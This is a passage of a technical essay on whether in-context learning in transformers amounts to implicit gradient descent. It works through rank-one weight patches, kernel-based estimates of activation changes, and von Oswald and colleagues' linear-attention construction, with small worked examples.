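Dherin and colleagues avoid the softmax problem by taking the attention output as given. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query without the context and $d$ the context-induced change, so that the output with the context is $a + d$. The next operation is multiplication by $W$, the first matrix of the MLP. They look for a matrix $M$ that makes up for the missing context:

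$$(W + M)\,a = W(a + d), \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad M a = W d$$

Their solution, which they call the minimal token-patch, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W d)\, a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the update by $a$ gives $Wd$, because $a^{\top}a$ cancels the denominator. The rest of the MLP then receives exactly the same input as it would with the context. The formula works for any layer that can take in a context, whether or not the weights are trained, provided that $a$ isn't zero.

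For example, let $W$ have rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, let $a = (1, 1)$, and let the context change it by $d = (1, 0)$. With the context, the MLP's first matrix receives $(2, 1)$ and outputs $(2, 2)$. Without it, the matrix receives $(1, 1)$ and outputs $(1, 2)$. The patch has to add $Wd = (1, 0)$, and since $\lVert a \rVert^2 = 2$, the formula gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

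The patched matrix has rows $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 2)$, and it turns $(1, 1)$ into $(2, 2)$ as required.

### One activation change fits many weight updates

A patch with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$ would have worked equally well, since it also maps $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$. The two patches have the same effect on this query but not on others. For the attention output $a' = (1, -1)$, the original weight matrix gives $(1, -2)$. Dherin and colleagues' patch leaves that result unchanged, because $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, while the alternative changes it to $(2, -2)$. The context's effect on one activation therefore doesn't determine which weight update the context is equivalent to.

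The equation $Ma = Wd$ determines only the part of each row of $M$ that lies along $a$, and the part at right angles to $a$ can be anything. In one experiment, Dherin and colleagues used attention outputs of 32 numbers and an MLP matrix with 128 rows, so $M$ has 4,096 entries but only 128 equations to satisfy. $M$ may be even less constrained if only the final output has to match, because the rest of the MLP can map different inputs to the same result.

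To select one matrix, Dherin and colleagues choose the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This sets the free part of every row to zero and leaves the formula above. In the example the norm is about 0.71, compared with 1 for the alternative. Limiting the choice to rank-one matrices would not have been enough, because they show that every matrix of the form

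$$\frac{(W d)\, w^{\top}}{w \cdot a}$$

solves the equation, for any vector $w$ that isn't at right angles to $a$. Setting $w = a$ gives their patch, and $w = (1, 0)$ gives the alternative.

This matters for anyone who compares weight updates by their cosine, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. The two patches in the example have a cosine of 0.71. Setting $w = (3, -2)$ gives a third patch, with rows $(3, -2)$ and $(0, 0)$, whose cosine with the minimal one is only 0.20. All three have the same effect on the query. A low cosine between an implicit update and an explicit gradient update may therefore reflect the rule for choosing the patch, and doesn't show that the two updates would affect the query differently.

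The minimum-norm patch leaves the output unchanged for any input vector orthogonal to $a$, a property that Dherin and colleagues call conservative. Choosing this patch is reasonable, but nothing in the forward pass is a reason to choose it over other patches. The patch also doesn't predict how the demonstrations would affect other queries.

### A new patch for each query

Suppose the same demonstrations change the attention output for the second query, with $a' = (1, -1)$, by $d' = (0, 1)$. The formula gives a patch with rows $(0, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$, which shares no nonzero entry with the first patch. Applying the first patch to the second query would have no effect, even though the demonstrations do affect that query.

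For linear attention, Dherin and colleagues separate the part that depends on the context from the part that depends on the query. The change $d$ is then the sum of the outer products $v_i k_i^{\top}$ multiplied by the query vector $q$, so the patch becomes

$$\Delta W = W \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big) \frac{q\, a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

The matrix in brackets is the dual form's matrix, and it is the same for every query if the layer's inputs are held fixed. The last factor changes with $q$ and $a$. With the softmax, even the demonstrations' contribution depends on the query.

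One matrix can sometimes work for several queries. Adding the two patches gives a matrix with rows $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1, -1)$, which is correct for both. But being correct for both also determines the matrix's effect on every other query. For $a'' = (1, 0)$, halfway between the two, it would be correct only if the demonstrations changed the attention output by $(0.5, 0.5)$, the average of $d$ and $d'$. For one patch to work for all queries, $d$ would have to be a linear function of $a$, at least after multiplication by $W$, which attention doesn't guarantee. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) therefore fits one fixed, approximate patch to a collection of examples.

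Gradient descent on the demonstrations produces a single update for all queries. That update is a sum of terms $-\eta\,\delta_i a_i^{\top}$, in which $a_i$ is the vector that the matrix received for a demonstration token. The patch has the query's own vector in that position. The cosine between two outer products is the product of the cosines of their factors, so for one demonstration token,

$$\cos(\Delta W,\; -\delta_i a_i^{\top}) = \cos(W d,\, -\delta_i)\;\cos(a,\, a_i)$$

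If the query's vector and the demonstration's vector have a cosine of 0.5, the two updates can't have a cosine above 0.5, even if the gradient step would move this token's output in exactly the right direction. A high cosine may also come partly from similar inputs, which is weak evidence of whether the model learned from the demonstrations.

### Skip connections, several layers and current models

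The derivation so far leaves out the skip connection, through which the attention output also enters the residual stream directly. The patch corrects the MLP's input, but without the context, the residual stream still lacks $d$. Dherin and colleagues add $d$ to the bias vector at the end of the MLP, which restores the block's output exactly, so part of the weight update is the activation change itself, stored as a bias. They compare $d$ to steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

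For several layers, the argument goes one layer at a time. Once the first block is patched, it outputs the same vector for the query as it did with the context, so the second block receives the correct input and can be patched in the same way. For later layers, $d$ differs from the activation change measured by running the unmodified model with and without the context, because in the layer-by-layer procedure the query already carries what it took from the demonstrations in earlier layers, and only the current attention layer's access to them is removed.

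Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, criticised Dherin and colleagues' analysis because its residual block passes only the attention output to the MLP, while a real block also passes on the incoming stream. The current version of Dherin and colleagues' theorem includes the stream in $a$. Innocenti and Achour's version uses the full MLP input, after normalisation, and applies to every position in the sequence. In a five-layer model, they found that the patches for different positions were related in a similar pattern in every block, but the patches for the last position had no consistent relationship across blocks.

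To check the multi-layer theorem, Dherin and colleagues trained a 10-layer transformer on linear regression, computed all the patches, and ran the patched model without the context. Its intermediate outputs matched the original model's to about $10^{-6}$, averaged over 100 test tasks. This confirms that rounding errors don't build up much across ten layers. It isn't evidence about how the model learns, because the outputs must agree algebraically for any weights that keep $a$ away from zero.

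Many current models have no bias vectors to store $d$ in. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) shows where $d$ can go instead. In these models, two matrices usually process the MLP's input in parallel, and each gets a rank-one patch of the familiar form. In blocks like those of Meta's Llama models, the MLP's last matrix gets another rank-one patch that adds $d$ to the output. Blocks like those of Google's Gemma models normalise the MLP's output and then multiply each entry by a trained scale factor, so $d$ can be added by adjusting these factors. This requires dividing by the entries of the normalised output, some of which may be very close to zero.

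The division can cause errors at low precision. Goldwaser and colleagues had Gemma 3 1B write a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. For each new token, they recomputed the patches to absorb the prompt and everything generated so far into the weights, then compared the patched model's choice with the unmodified model's. Every token matched with 32-bit numbers, and 87.5% matched with a 16-bit format. Making most of the correction in the MLP's last matrix raised the 16-bit figure to 100%. Falcon-7B, which doesn't normalise the MLP's output, matched on every token even with the basic method and 16-bit numbers.

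Goldwaser and colleagues' general theorem requires that parameter changes can compensate for any change in the MLP's input and can add any desired vector to its output. The second condition fails if a block normalises the MLP's output to a fixed length and its scale factors can't change. The output can then change by only a limited amount, so no parameter update can add a large enough $d$. They know of no real model built this way.

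Some of the cases they cover show that a patch reveals little about the original computation. In GPT-J, an older open model, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so within a block the MLP never receives the attention output. A patch to the MLP can still reproduce the effect of the demonstrations on that block, even though the demonstrations acted through attention alone. The location of an implicit update is also a choice. In theory, one could absorb an entire prompt into the last layer and leave the others unchanged. This was numerically unreliable in their tests, but patching only the last few layers worked well.

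### The patches as gradient steps

Dherin and colleagues also describe how the patch develops as the context grows. Let $a_i$ now be the attention output for the query after the first $i$ context tokens, so $a_0$ is the output without context, and let $W_i$ be the MLP matrix with the corresponding patch added. Subtracting one patched matrix from the next gives

$$W_{i+1} - W_i = \frac{W_0\,(a_{i+1} - a_i)\, a_0^{\top}}{\lVert a_0 \rVert^2}$$

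Their Proposition 2.6 writes this as a step of gradient descent, $W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla L_i(W_i)$. The learning rate $h$ is $1/\lVert a_0 \rVert^2$, and the loss for step $i$ is

$$L_i(W) = \text{trace}(\Delta_i^{\top} W), \qquad \Delta_i = W_0\,(a_i - a_{i+1})\,a_0^{\top}$$

The trace multiplies each entry of $\Delta_i$ by the matching entry of $W$ and sums the products, so its gradient with respect to $W$ is $\Delta_i$. In the running example, suppose one token moves the attention output from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.5, 1)$ and the next moves it to $(2, 1)$. Each step adds a matrix with rows $(0.25, 0.25)$ and $(0, 0)$, and after two steps the total equals the patch computed earlier.

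According to Remark 2.7, any sequence of additive changes can be described as gradient-descent steps. For example, if a single weight takes the arbitrary values 0, 3, 1 and 8 in turn, its changes are $+3$, $-2$ and $+7$. With a learning rate of 1, these are exact gradient steps on the losses $-3w$, $2w$ and $-7w$. These losses couldn't have been used to predict the sequence, because each one is derived from the change it is supposed to explain. Ordinary gradient descent uses a loss chosen in advance, whose gradient at the current weights determines the next step.

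Goldwaser and colleagues derive similar losses for Llama- and Gemma-style blocks. Remark 2.7 applies to these losses too, because they are linear in the weights and take their coefficients from the activation changes, although Goldwaser and colleagues describe their updates as "not merely algebraic rearrangements". Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that the existence of such an update doesn't imply that the transformer runs this learning algorithm.

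A more familiar loss doesn't solve the problem. The complete patch is exactly one gradient step on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W a - t \rVert^2$, with learning rate $1/\lVert a \rVert^2$ and target $t = W_0(a + d)$. This loss is not linear and has a minimum, but its only training example is the query, and its target is the vector the MLP's first matrix produced when the context was present. Computing that target requires first running the model with the demonstrations, whereas gradient descent on the demonstrations would have to compute the update from their inputs and labels.

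The path isn't unique either. Dherin and colleagues give an alternative procedure that removes tokens from the front of the context one at a time and absorbs each into the weights. Suppose that in the example the attention output is $(1, 2)$ with only the second token present. Absorbing the first token and then the second gives a final matrix with rows $(1.4, 0.6)$ and $(0.2, 1.8)$, whereas the other procedure ended with rows $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 2)$. Both matrices turn $(1, 1)$ into $(2, 2)$, but the same two tokens have two "learning trajectories" with different final weights.

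According to Dherin and colleagues, the content that remains in the gradient-descent reading is the specific structure of $\Delta_i$, which measures how much the next token changes the attention output for the query. A token that doesn't change this output produces no update. This is a useful way to describe a token's influence, but it doesn't show that the influence improves the answer. For evidence that it does, they look outside the proposition, to a choice of weights for which the update is a least-squares gradient and to a comparison with actual fine-tuning.

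### Attention compared with a recurrent layer

The successive updates can also differ between architectures, even though the patch formula applies to all of them. Dherin and colleagues replaced the attention layer with a recurrent layer, which reads the sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary. They trained this model on the same kind of linear regression and measured the size of $W_{i+1} - W_i$ as they added examples to the prompt. The updates shrank smoothly towards zero with attention, but stayed erratic and did not converge with the recurrent layer. Dherin and colleagues propose that this explains why standard recurrent networks are worse at learning in context.

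From the formula above, the size of each update is

$$\lVert W_{i+1} - W_i \rVert = \frac{\lVert W_0\,(a_{i+1} - a_i) \rVert}{\lVert a_0 \rVert}$$

The experiment therefore measures how much one more example changes the layer's output for the query. In softmax attention, some of the decline in this change would occur without any learning. If all tokens receive equal weight, the output is an average, and the hundredth token moves it by only a hundredth of the distance between that token's value and the average so far. A recurrent layer doesn't inherently average its inputs this way, so its latest input can have a large effect however long the sequence is. An untrained attention layer could serve as a control for the averaging effect. Convergence alone also doesn't show that the layer is accurate, since a layer whose output didn't depend on its context would converge immediately.

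## Predicting the activation change a gradient step would cause

The rank-one patch starts from an activation change and gives a weight update with the same effect. The reverse calculation starts from an explicit gradient update on the demonstrations and predicts how it would change the query's activations. Dai and colleagues measured this change by fine-tuning a model and running it on the query. A formula for the change also shows what it depends on, and therefore what conditions are needed for it to match the change caused by the context.

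### One linear layer

As the earlier two-by-two example showed, a gradient step on a linear layer shifts the output for a new input in proportion to its dot product with the training input. Let $e$ be the error signal with its sign reversed, so that $e$ points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. (Dai and colleagues' version of $e$ includes the learning rate, which stays separate here.) For a layer with weights $W$, a training input $x'$ and a query $x$, the shift is

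$$\Delta (Wx) = \eta\, e\,(x' \cdot x)$$

Take $x' = (1, 0)$, $e = (1, -1)$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The query $(1, 1)$ has a dot product of 1 with the training input, so its output moves by $(0.1, -0.1)$, along $e$. The query $(0, 1)$ has a dot product of 0, so its output doesn't move. The query $(-1, 0)$ has a dot product of −1, so its output moves by $(-0.1, 0.1)$, opposite to $e$. If this last output needed the same correction as the training example's, the step would make it worse.

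Among inputs of the same norm, the training input has the largest activation change. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) use this in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* to estimate how much a gradient step changes a network, and note that the equality they rely on generally fails for other inputs. For a query with the same norm as the training input, the change equals the training input's change multiplied by the cosine between the two inputs.

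### The first-order formula and its kernel

A deep network's activations are not linear in its weights, but the effect of a small enough update is approximately linear. Let $\theta$ be the list of all the weights and $h(x)$ the query's activation at some layer. The Jacobian $J_x$ is a table with one row for each number in the activation and one column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that number changes with that weight. Then

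$$\Delta h(x) \approx J_x\, \Delta\theta = -\eta\, J_x \nabla_\theta L$$

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this table would have about 440 billion entries. Automatic differentiation can compute the product $J_x\, \Delta\theta$ without building the table, using about as much compute as a few forward passes.

The weight gradient can also be written in terms of activations. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation of demonstration token $i$ at the same layer. Weights in later layers can't affect $h(x)$, and the chain rule gives the gradient for the remaining weights as $\sum_i J_i^{\top} g_i$. Substituting this gives the kernel form:

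$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\eta \sum_i K(x, i)\, g_i, \qquad K(x, i) = J_x J_i^{\top}$$

$K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the two activations depend on the weights. For the linear layer, $K$ is $x_i \cdot x$ times the identity matrix and $-g_i$ is $e$, which gives the earlier formula again. A layer cannot evaluate this formula directly during a forward pass because of layer causality, since computing $g_i$ requires a backward pass through the later layers.

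The same derivation works for the model's predictions. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) carries it out for classifiers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a version for language models, which it credits to Ren and Sutherland. After one step on a training example $x'$, the log probabilities for $x$ change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(x) = -\eta\, A(x)\, K(x, x')\, G(x') + O(\eta^2)$$

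Here $G$ is the loss gradient with respect to the logits (the inputs to the final softmax) for the training example, and $K$ is the kernel for logits. Multiplying by $A$ subtracts the average change in the logits, weighted by the current probabilities, because raising every logit equally does not change the probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula only to the first token of an answer, since later tokens depend on earlier ones. This is enough for the sentiment prompt, whose answer is a single word.

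### An activation need not follow its own gradient

It would be convenient to skip the kernel and assume that a gradient step on the weights moves each activation along its own descent direction, $-g$. This would be correct to first order if the loss depended on the weights only through that activation and $J J^{\top}$ were a multiple of the identity. Even two linear layers violate the second condition. If $h = W_2 W_1 x$, then

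$$J J^{\top} = \lVert W_1 x \rVert^2\, I + \lVert x \rVert^2\, W_2 W_2^{\top}$$

Suppose $x$ and $W_1 x$ both have length 1, and $W_2$ multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. In this case, the matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 2. If the descent direction for an activation is $(1, 1)$, the gradient step moves the activation along $(10, 2)$, which is about 34 degrees away from the descent direction.

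This term can't move the activation against its descent direction, $-g$, because its dot product with $-g$ is $\eta \lVert J^{\top} g \rVert^2$, which is never negative. However, the terms from other tokens can do so. In the linear example, suppose the training sequence contains a second token with input $(-2, 0)$ and the same $e$. The first token's output then moves by $0.1 \times (1 - 2)\,e = -0.1\,e$, directly opposite to its descent direction, while the second token's moves by $0.1 \times (-2 + 4)\,e = 0.2\,e$. The total loss still falls, because the second token's loss falls by more than the first token's rises.

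If a query is outside the training data, only the terms from other tokens contribute to its activation change. The loss on the demonstrations doesn't include the query's label, so only the kernel connects this change to the direction that would improve the query's answer.

In an appendix to *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared activation gradients with real activation changes. Much of their work on stopping a model from acquiring harmful traits from its training data relied on these gradients. For each of 100 sequences of "evil" text, they took one step of plain gradient descent on that sequence, updating all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, and measured how the sequence's activations changed. On average, the changes had a positive cosine with $-g$, but Grant and colleagues conclude that the two are not equivalent in practice.

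The positive sign is weak evidence of agreement. To first order, summing the dot products of the activation changes with $-g$ over all tokens of the training sequence gives $\eta \lVert \sum_t J_t^{\top} g_t \rVert^2$, which can't be negative. The test also measured the changes on the training sequence itself, whereas a comparison with prompting needs the change for a separate query.

A more informative test used a single direction, an "evil" vector that Grant and colleagues obtained by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless answers from its average on malicious ones. The descent direction had a positive component along this vector at every layer, but the actual change had a positive component only in the later layers. The activation gradient therefore predicted movement along this vector poorly in the earlier layers.

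It better predicted how an intervention would alter the step. Adding the vector to the activations at layer 20 during training changed the cosine between the descent direction and the vector from 0.0122 to −0.0214. Compared with an ordinary step, a real step under this intervention moved the activations less towards the vector, or further away from it, in 88% of sequences at layer 16 and in all sequences at layers 20 and 24. When prompts asking for malicious answers were placed before the training text, the cosine fell only to 0.0023, and the real change shifted the same way in 67% of sequences at layer 16 and 93% at layers 20 and 24.

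### Direct and inherited changes

The Jacobian combines the effects of all the weights up to a layer. For a layer that computes $h_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1}$, Yang and colleagues separate them exactly:

$$\Delta h_\ell = \Delta W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1} + W_\ell\, \Delta h_{\ell-1} + \Delta W_\ell\, \Delta h_{\ell-1}$$

The first term is the direct change, caused by the update to the layer's own weights. The second is the change inherited from earlier layers, passed through the old weights. The third is the weight change applied to the change in the input. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-part version that counts this third term as part of the direct change. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) does the same, so its direct change is proportional to the dot product of the input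 during the training step and the new input after it.

A network with one weight per layer shows how the terms behave. Let the weights be 2 and then 3, the input 1 and the target 7, with half the squared error as the loss. The output is 6 and the error signal is −1, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the weights become 2.3 and 3.2. The output rises to 7.36, and the change of 1.36 splits as in the middle row:

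| Learning rate | Direct | Inherited | Product | First-order estimate | Actual change | Actual change ÷ rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.0006 | 0.13 | 0.1306 | 13.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 1.3 | 1.36 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 13 | 19 | 19 |

The inherited change is more than twice the direct one here, and it doesn't generally become negligible in large networks. Haas and colleagues use the term "maximal stable feature learning" only for layers in which neither part vanishes or blows up as the network gets wider. In a transformer, the inherited part also includes changes at other tokens, which reach the query through attention.

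A prompt does not change the weights, so the change in the output of an MLP's first matrix is entirely inherited, $W d$ in the notation of the rank-one patch. The patch replaces it with an equal direct change, $\Delta W a$. Fine-tuning the whole model produces all three terms, so a formula that uses only a layer's own gradient predicts only part of the change in that layer's activations. An experiment can isolate the direct part by updating one layer and freezing the layers before it.

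### When the first-order estimate fails

The estimate leaves out the product, which grows with the square of the learning rate. In the table, the product is under 0.5% of the change at a rate of 0.01 but almost a third at a rate of 1. Haas and colleagues summarise earlier results on how two-layer linear networks behave at different learning rates. If $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of the loss at the start, training converges steadily at rates below $2/\lambda$ and diverges above $4/\lambda$. Between these limits, the loss first rises while the curvature falls, and then the loss falls too. For the small network in the table, $\lambda$ is about 12.1, so the limits are about 0.17 and 0.33. At a rate of 1, the output jumps from 6 to 25, and further steps make it diverge.

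The size of the error also matters. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) calculates one gradient step for a three-layer linear network and finds a single higher-order term, proportional to the square of the error signal. In a very wide network, this term matters during pretraining but vanishes during fine-tuning, assuming the pretrained model's error is already small. That assumption is doubtful for tasks like those on which Skianis and Likas's model scored 0.3% without demonstrations.

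Over many steps, both the gradients and the kernel can change. The changing gradient matters even when the kernel is constant, as in the earlier one-weight regression. There, the first step moved the prediction by 1.8 and the second by only 0.9, because the error had shrunk. Grant and colleagues saw a similar effect in a language model. Over a full training run without intervention, the cosine between the descent direction and the "evil" vector fell from 0.0122 to −0.0041 as the model acquired the trait. Multiplying the first step's effect by the number of steps would therefore have given a poor estimate of the final change.

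It is less clear how constant the kernel is in language models. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that the kernel stays nearly fixed in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and small learning rates. For language models, it cites evidence from Ren and Sutherland for a weaker claim, that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the kernel as relatively stable in an experiment on handwritten digits. However, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on fine-tuning assumed that models stay close to their linear approximation without measuring how close. Anyone using the formula over many steps should measure how close the model in question stays.

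The kernel form also fails for Adam, which most language-model training uses in some version. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by almost exactly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. If the training input in the linear example is changed to $x' = (1, 0.1)$, a plain step moves the output for the query $(0, 1)$ by $0.01\,e$, while Adam moves it by $0.1\,e$. For the query $(1, -10)$, which is at right angles to $x'$, a plain step leaves the output unchanged, but Adam moves it by $-0.9\,e$. The estimate $J_x\, \Delta\theta$ still works for a small step if $\Delta\theta$ is Adam's actual update.

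This limits how far the results of the one-step test by Grant and colleagues apply to their own training runs. Those runs used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step, and trained only small low-rank matrices added to the frozen model. The test used plain gradient descent on all the weights.

For these reasons, a comparison should sweep the learning rate by taking the same step at several rates and dividing each activation change by its rate. This ratio is nearly constant where the first-order estimate holds, as in the first two rows of the table. At very low rates, rounding can erase the update, especially with 16-bit numbers. Within the reliable range, the direction of the change hardly depends on the rate, so its cosine with the context-induced change shouldn't either. If the cosine is high at only one larger rate, the match depends on higher-order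 effects. The sweep also shows which rate makes the change as long as the context-induced one, since the cosine doesn't measure length.

A learning rate that works for one model may not suit another. According to Haas and colleagues, theory implied that the highest stable rate should fall in inverse proportion to a network's width, but in practice the best rates often fall only in inverse proportion to the square root of the width. They attribute much of the discrepancy to cross-entropy loss, under which the logits can grow very large while the loss and the activations stay stable. A stable loss therefore doesn't show that a step was small enough for the first-order estimate to be accurate.

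### Descent from layer to layer

Activations also change within a single forward pass, as each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Jastrzębski and colleagues call it iterative inference when these additions move the activation down the loss gradient, which they observed in image classifiers. Applying their approximation to every block from $i$ onwards gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j}$$

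where $h_L$ is the final activation. This is accurate only if each block's output $F_j$ is small, so they also measured its size. In two of their four networks, the first few blocks changed the activation a great deal, by up to twice its own length, and later blocks changed it much less. Removing one of the first blocks in these networks ruined accuracy, while removing most of the later ones had little effect. They conclude that early blocks mainly build new representations and later blocks refine them. Many of the images that a late block corrected were ones the network had only just been getting wrong.

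Gradient descent repeats the same rule at each step, so if the later blocks were all taking plain gradient descent steps, one might expect them to work with shared weights. But when Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks with shared blocks, the activations exploded and the networks overfitted, although simple fixes reduced the problem.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the cosine measurement in Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer transformer language model, on about 16 million tokens of ordinary text. At every layer, the cosine between the layer's output and the loss gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. They joined the activations of all the tokens in a sequence into one vector of about 8.4 million numbers. For random vectors with that many entries, only 5%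 of cosines were below −0.0006, so chance can't explain the result. Still, a cosine of −0.05 means only 0.25% of the output's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest might carry information that later layers need or have little effect on the prediction.

The layers can't have been computing this gradient exactly, because it depends on later layers and on the actual next token, which isn't available to the model at that position. The negative cosines show that training produced layers whose outputs tend to reduce the loss. The text contained no deliberate demonstrations, so a test for in-context learning would add some to a prompt, measure how they change each layer's output for the query, and compare that change with the descent direction for the query's correct answer. Demonstrations with shuffled labels would be a useful control, since they keep the format and the permitted answers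 the same.

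## Testing the comparison on a one-layer model whose answer is known

Nobody knows how similar the change caused by context and the change caused by a gradient step would be if a pretrained language model were running gradient descent. A cosine of 0.2 could mean that the model does something else or that the measure compares the wrong vectors. One can separate these possibilities by first applying the measure to a model that provably takes a gradient step, where a low score would mean the measure is flawed. It also helps to test models that take no such step, because a high score is evidence of gradient descent only if these models score lower.

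von Oswald and colleagues supplied a suitable model, a single linear attention layer whose weights they worked out by hand. They then trained layers of the same kind to see whether training would find the same weights.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

In this construction, each demonstration is a single token $(x_i, y_i)$ that contains both the input and the label. The small model that the layer trains is $y = Wx$, with starting weights $W_0$, and the query token is $(x, -W_0 x)$. The layer's matrices, written in blocks for the input part and the label part of a token, are

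$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $P$ is the projection matrix that an attention layer applies to its sum of values before adding the result to the residual stream.

The key matrix keeps a token's input and erases its label, so the key of demonstration $i$ is $(x_i, 0)$. The query vector of token $j$ is likewise $(x_j, 0)$, and their dot product is $x_i \cdot x_j$. The value of demonstration $i$ is $(0,\, W_0 x_i - y_i)$, which contains the small model's error on that demonstration. The layer therefore leaves every token's input alone and adds to its label entry

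$$\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_j) = -\Delta W\, x_j$$

where $\Delta W$ is the small model's gradient step on half the mean squared error. The query's label entry goes from $-W_0 x$ to $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x$. Multiplying it by −1 at the output gives the prediction of the updated small model, which completes the proof.

The sum covers only the demonstrations, so the query token must not supply a key and value. This restriction is unnecessary if $W_0 = 0$, because the query token's value is then zero.

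For example, take the demonstrations $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, a query of 3, a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2. The gradient, averaged over the two examples, is $-(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4)/2 = -5$, so one step moves the weight from 0 to 1 and the prediction to 3. In the attention layer, the demonstrations' values have label entries of −2 and −4, and the projection multiplies their weighted sum by 0.1:

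| Token | Dot products with the two keys | Change in label entry | New label entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0.1 × (−2 − 8) = −1 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | 2 and 4 | 0.1 × (−4 − 16) = −2 | 2 |
| Query (3, 0) | 3 and 6 | 0.1 × (−6 − 24) = −3 | −3 |

Flipping the sign of the query's entry gives 3 again. The demonstrations' labels have become 1 and 2, the residuals left after subtracting the predictions of a weight of 1. A second layer could use these residuals to take another gradient-descent step.

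The labels are twice the inputs, so the correct answer is 6, which is also what exact least squares would predict. Both procedures predict 3, so accuracy alone can't explain their agreement.

The query's activation changes by −3, while the gradient step changes the prediction by +3, because the sign is flipped at the output. Comparing the two without accounting for this flip would give a cosine of −1, even though the model implements gradient descent exactly.

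Fine-tuning the layer itself would be misleading in another way. With no demonstrations to attend to, the layer predicts 0 whatever its weights are. Training it on the two demonstrations one at a time, without a context, would therefore produce no gradient and leave its weights unchanged. The strong correspondence fails for this layer, even though the layer performs gradient descent on the small model.

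### What a trained layer learns

von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on random regression tasks. For each task, they drew ten random weights for a linear "teacher", ten demonstrations with inputs of ten numbers between −1 and 1, and one query. The labels had no noise. The training loss was the squared error on the query, and every training step used new tasks, so nothing in the objective referred to gradient descent.

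The layer could have learned many solutions other than the construction. Each token has 11 entries, and the query's prediction depends on 121 entries of the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^{\top} W_Q$. With $W_0 = 0$, the construction sets 110 of these to zero and leaves one free quantity, the learning rate.

For the comparison, the researchers chose this rate by minimising the constructed layer's error over 10,000 tasks. Choosing it to match the trained layer instead would have made agreement easier to obtain. On another 10,000 tasks, they then compared the two layers' predictions and their sensitivities, which are the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query's input. A linear layer's prediction has the form $\Delta W x$, so its sensitivity is $\Delta W$, the weights of the small model that it has fitted to the demonstrations. Comparing sensitivities is therefore a way to compare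 the fitted models without having to find them in the activations. In the worked example, the sensitivity is 1 by both routes.

Across five random seeds, the trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step. The researchers describe the alignment of the two models as almost perfect and plot it over training, but they don't give a value for the cosine in the text.

They also compared the weights, because two layers can compute the same function with different weights. Multiplying $P W_V$ by a number and dividing $W_K^{\top} W_Q$ by the same number does not change the output. After correcting for this scaling, they found that the trained products closely resembled the constructed ones. Averaging the two layers' corrected products gave a layer with the same loss as either original. The average of two unrelated solutions usually performs much worse than either, so this is further evidence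 that training had found the constructed solution.

The layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent. Suppose all the inputs in the worked example double while the true weight stays at 2. The demonstrations become $(2, 4)$ and $(4, 8)$, and one step of gradient descent at the old rate of 0.2 moves the weight to 4. A least-squares solver would still find 2. When von Oswald and colleagues widened the range of inputs beyond what the layer had seen in training, its loss rose along with that of gradient descent. The two also matched when the teachers' weights were larger. Applying the trained layer repeatedly made the predictions diverge, and so did repeating gradient steps at the tuned rate. With every update scaled down to 75% of its size, both reduced the loss steadily over 50 applications.

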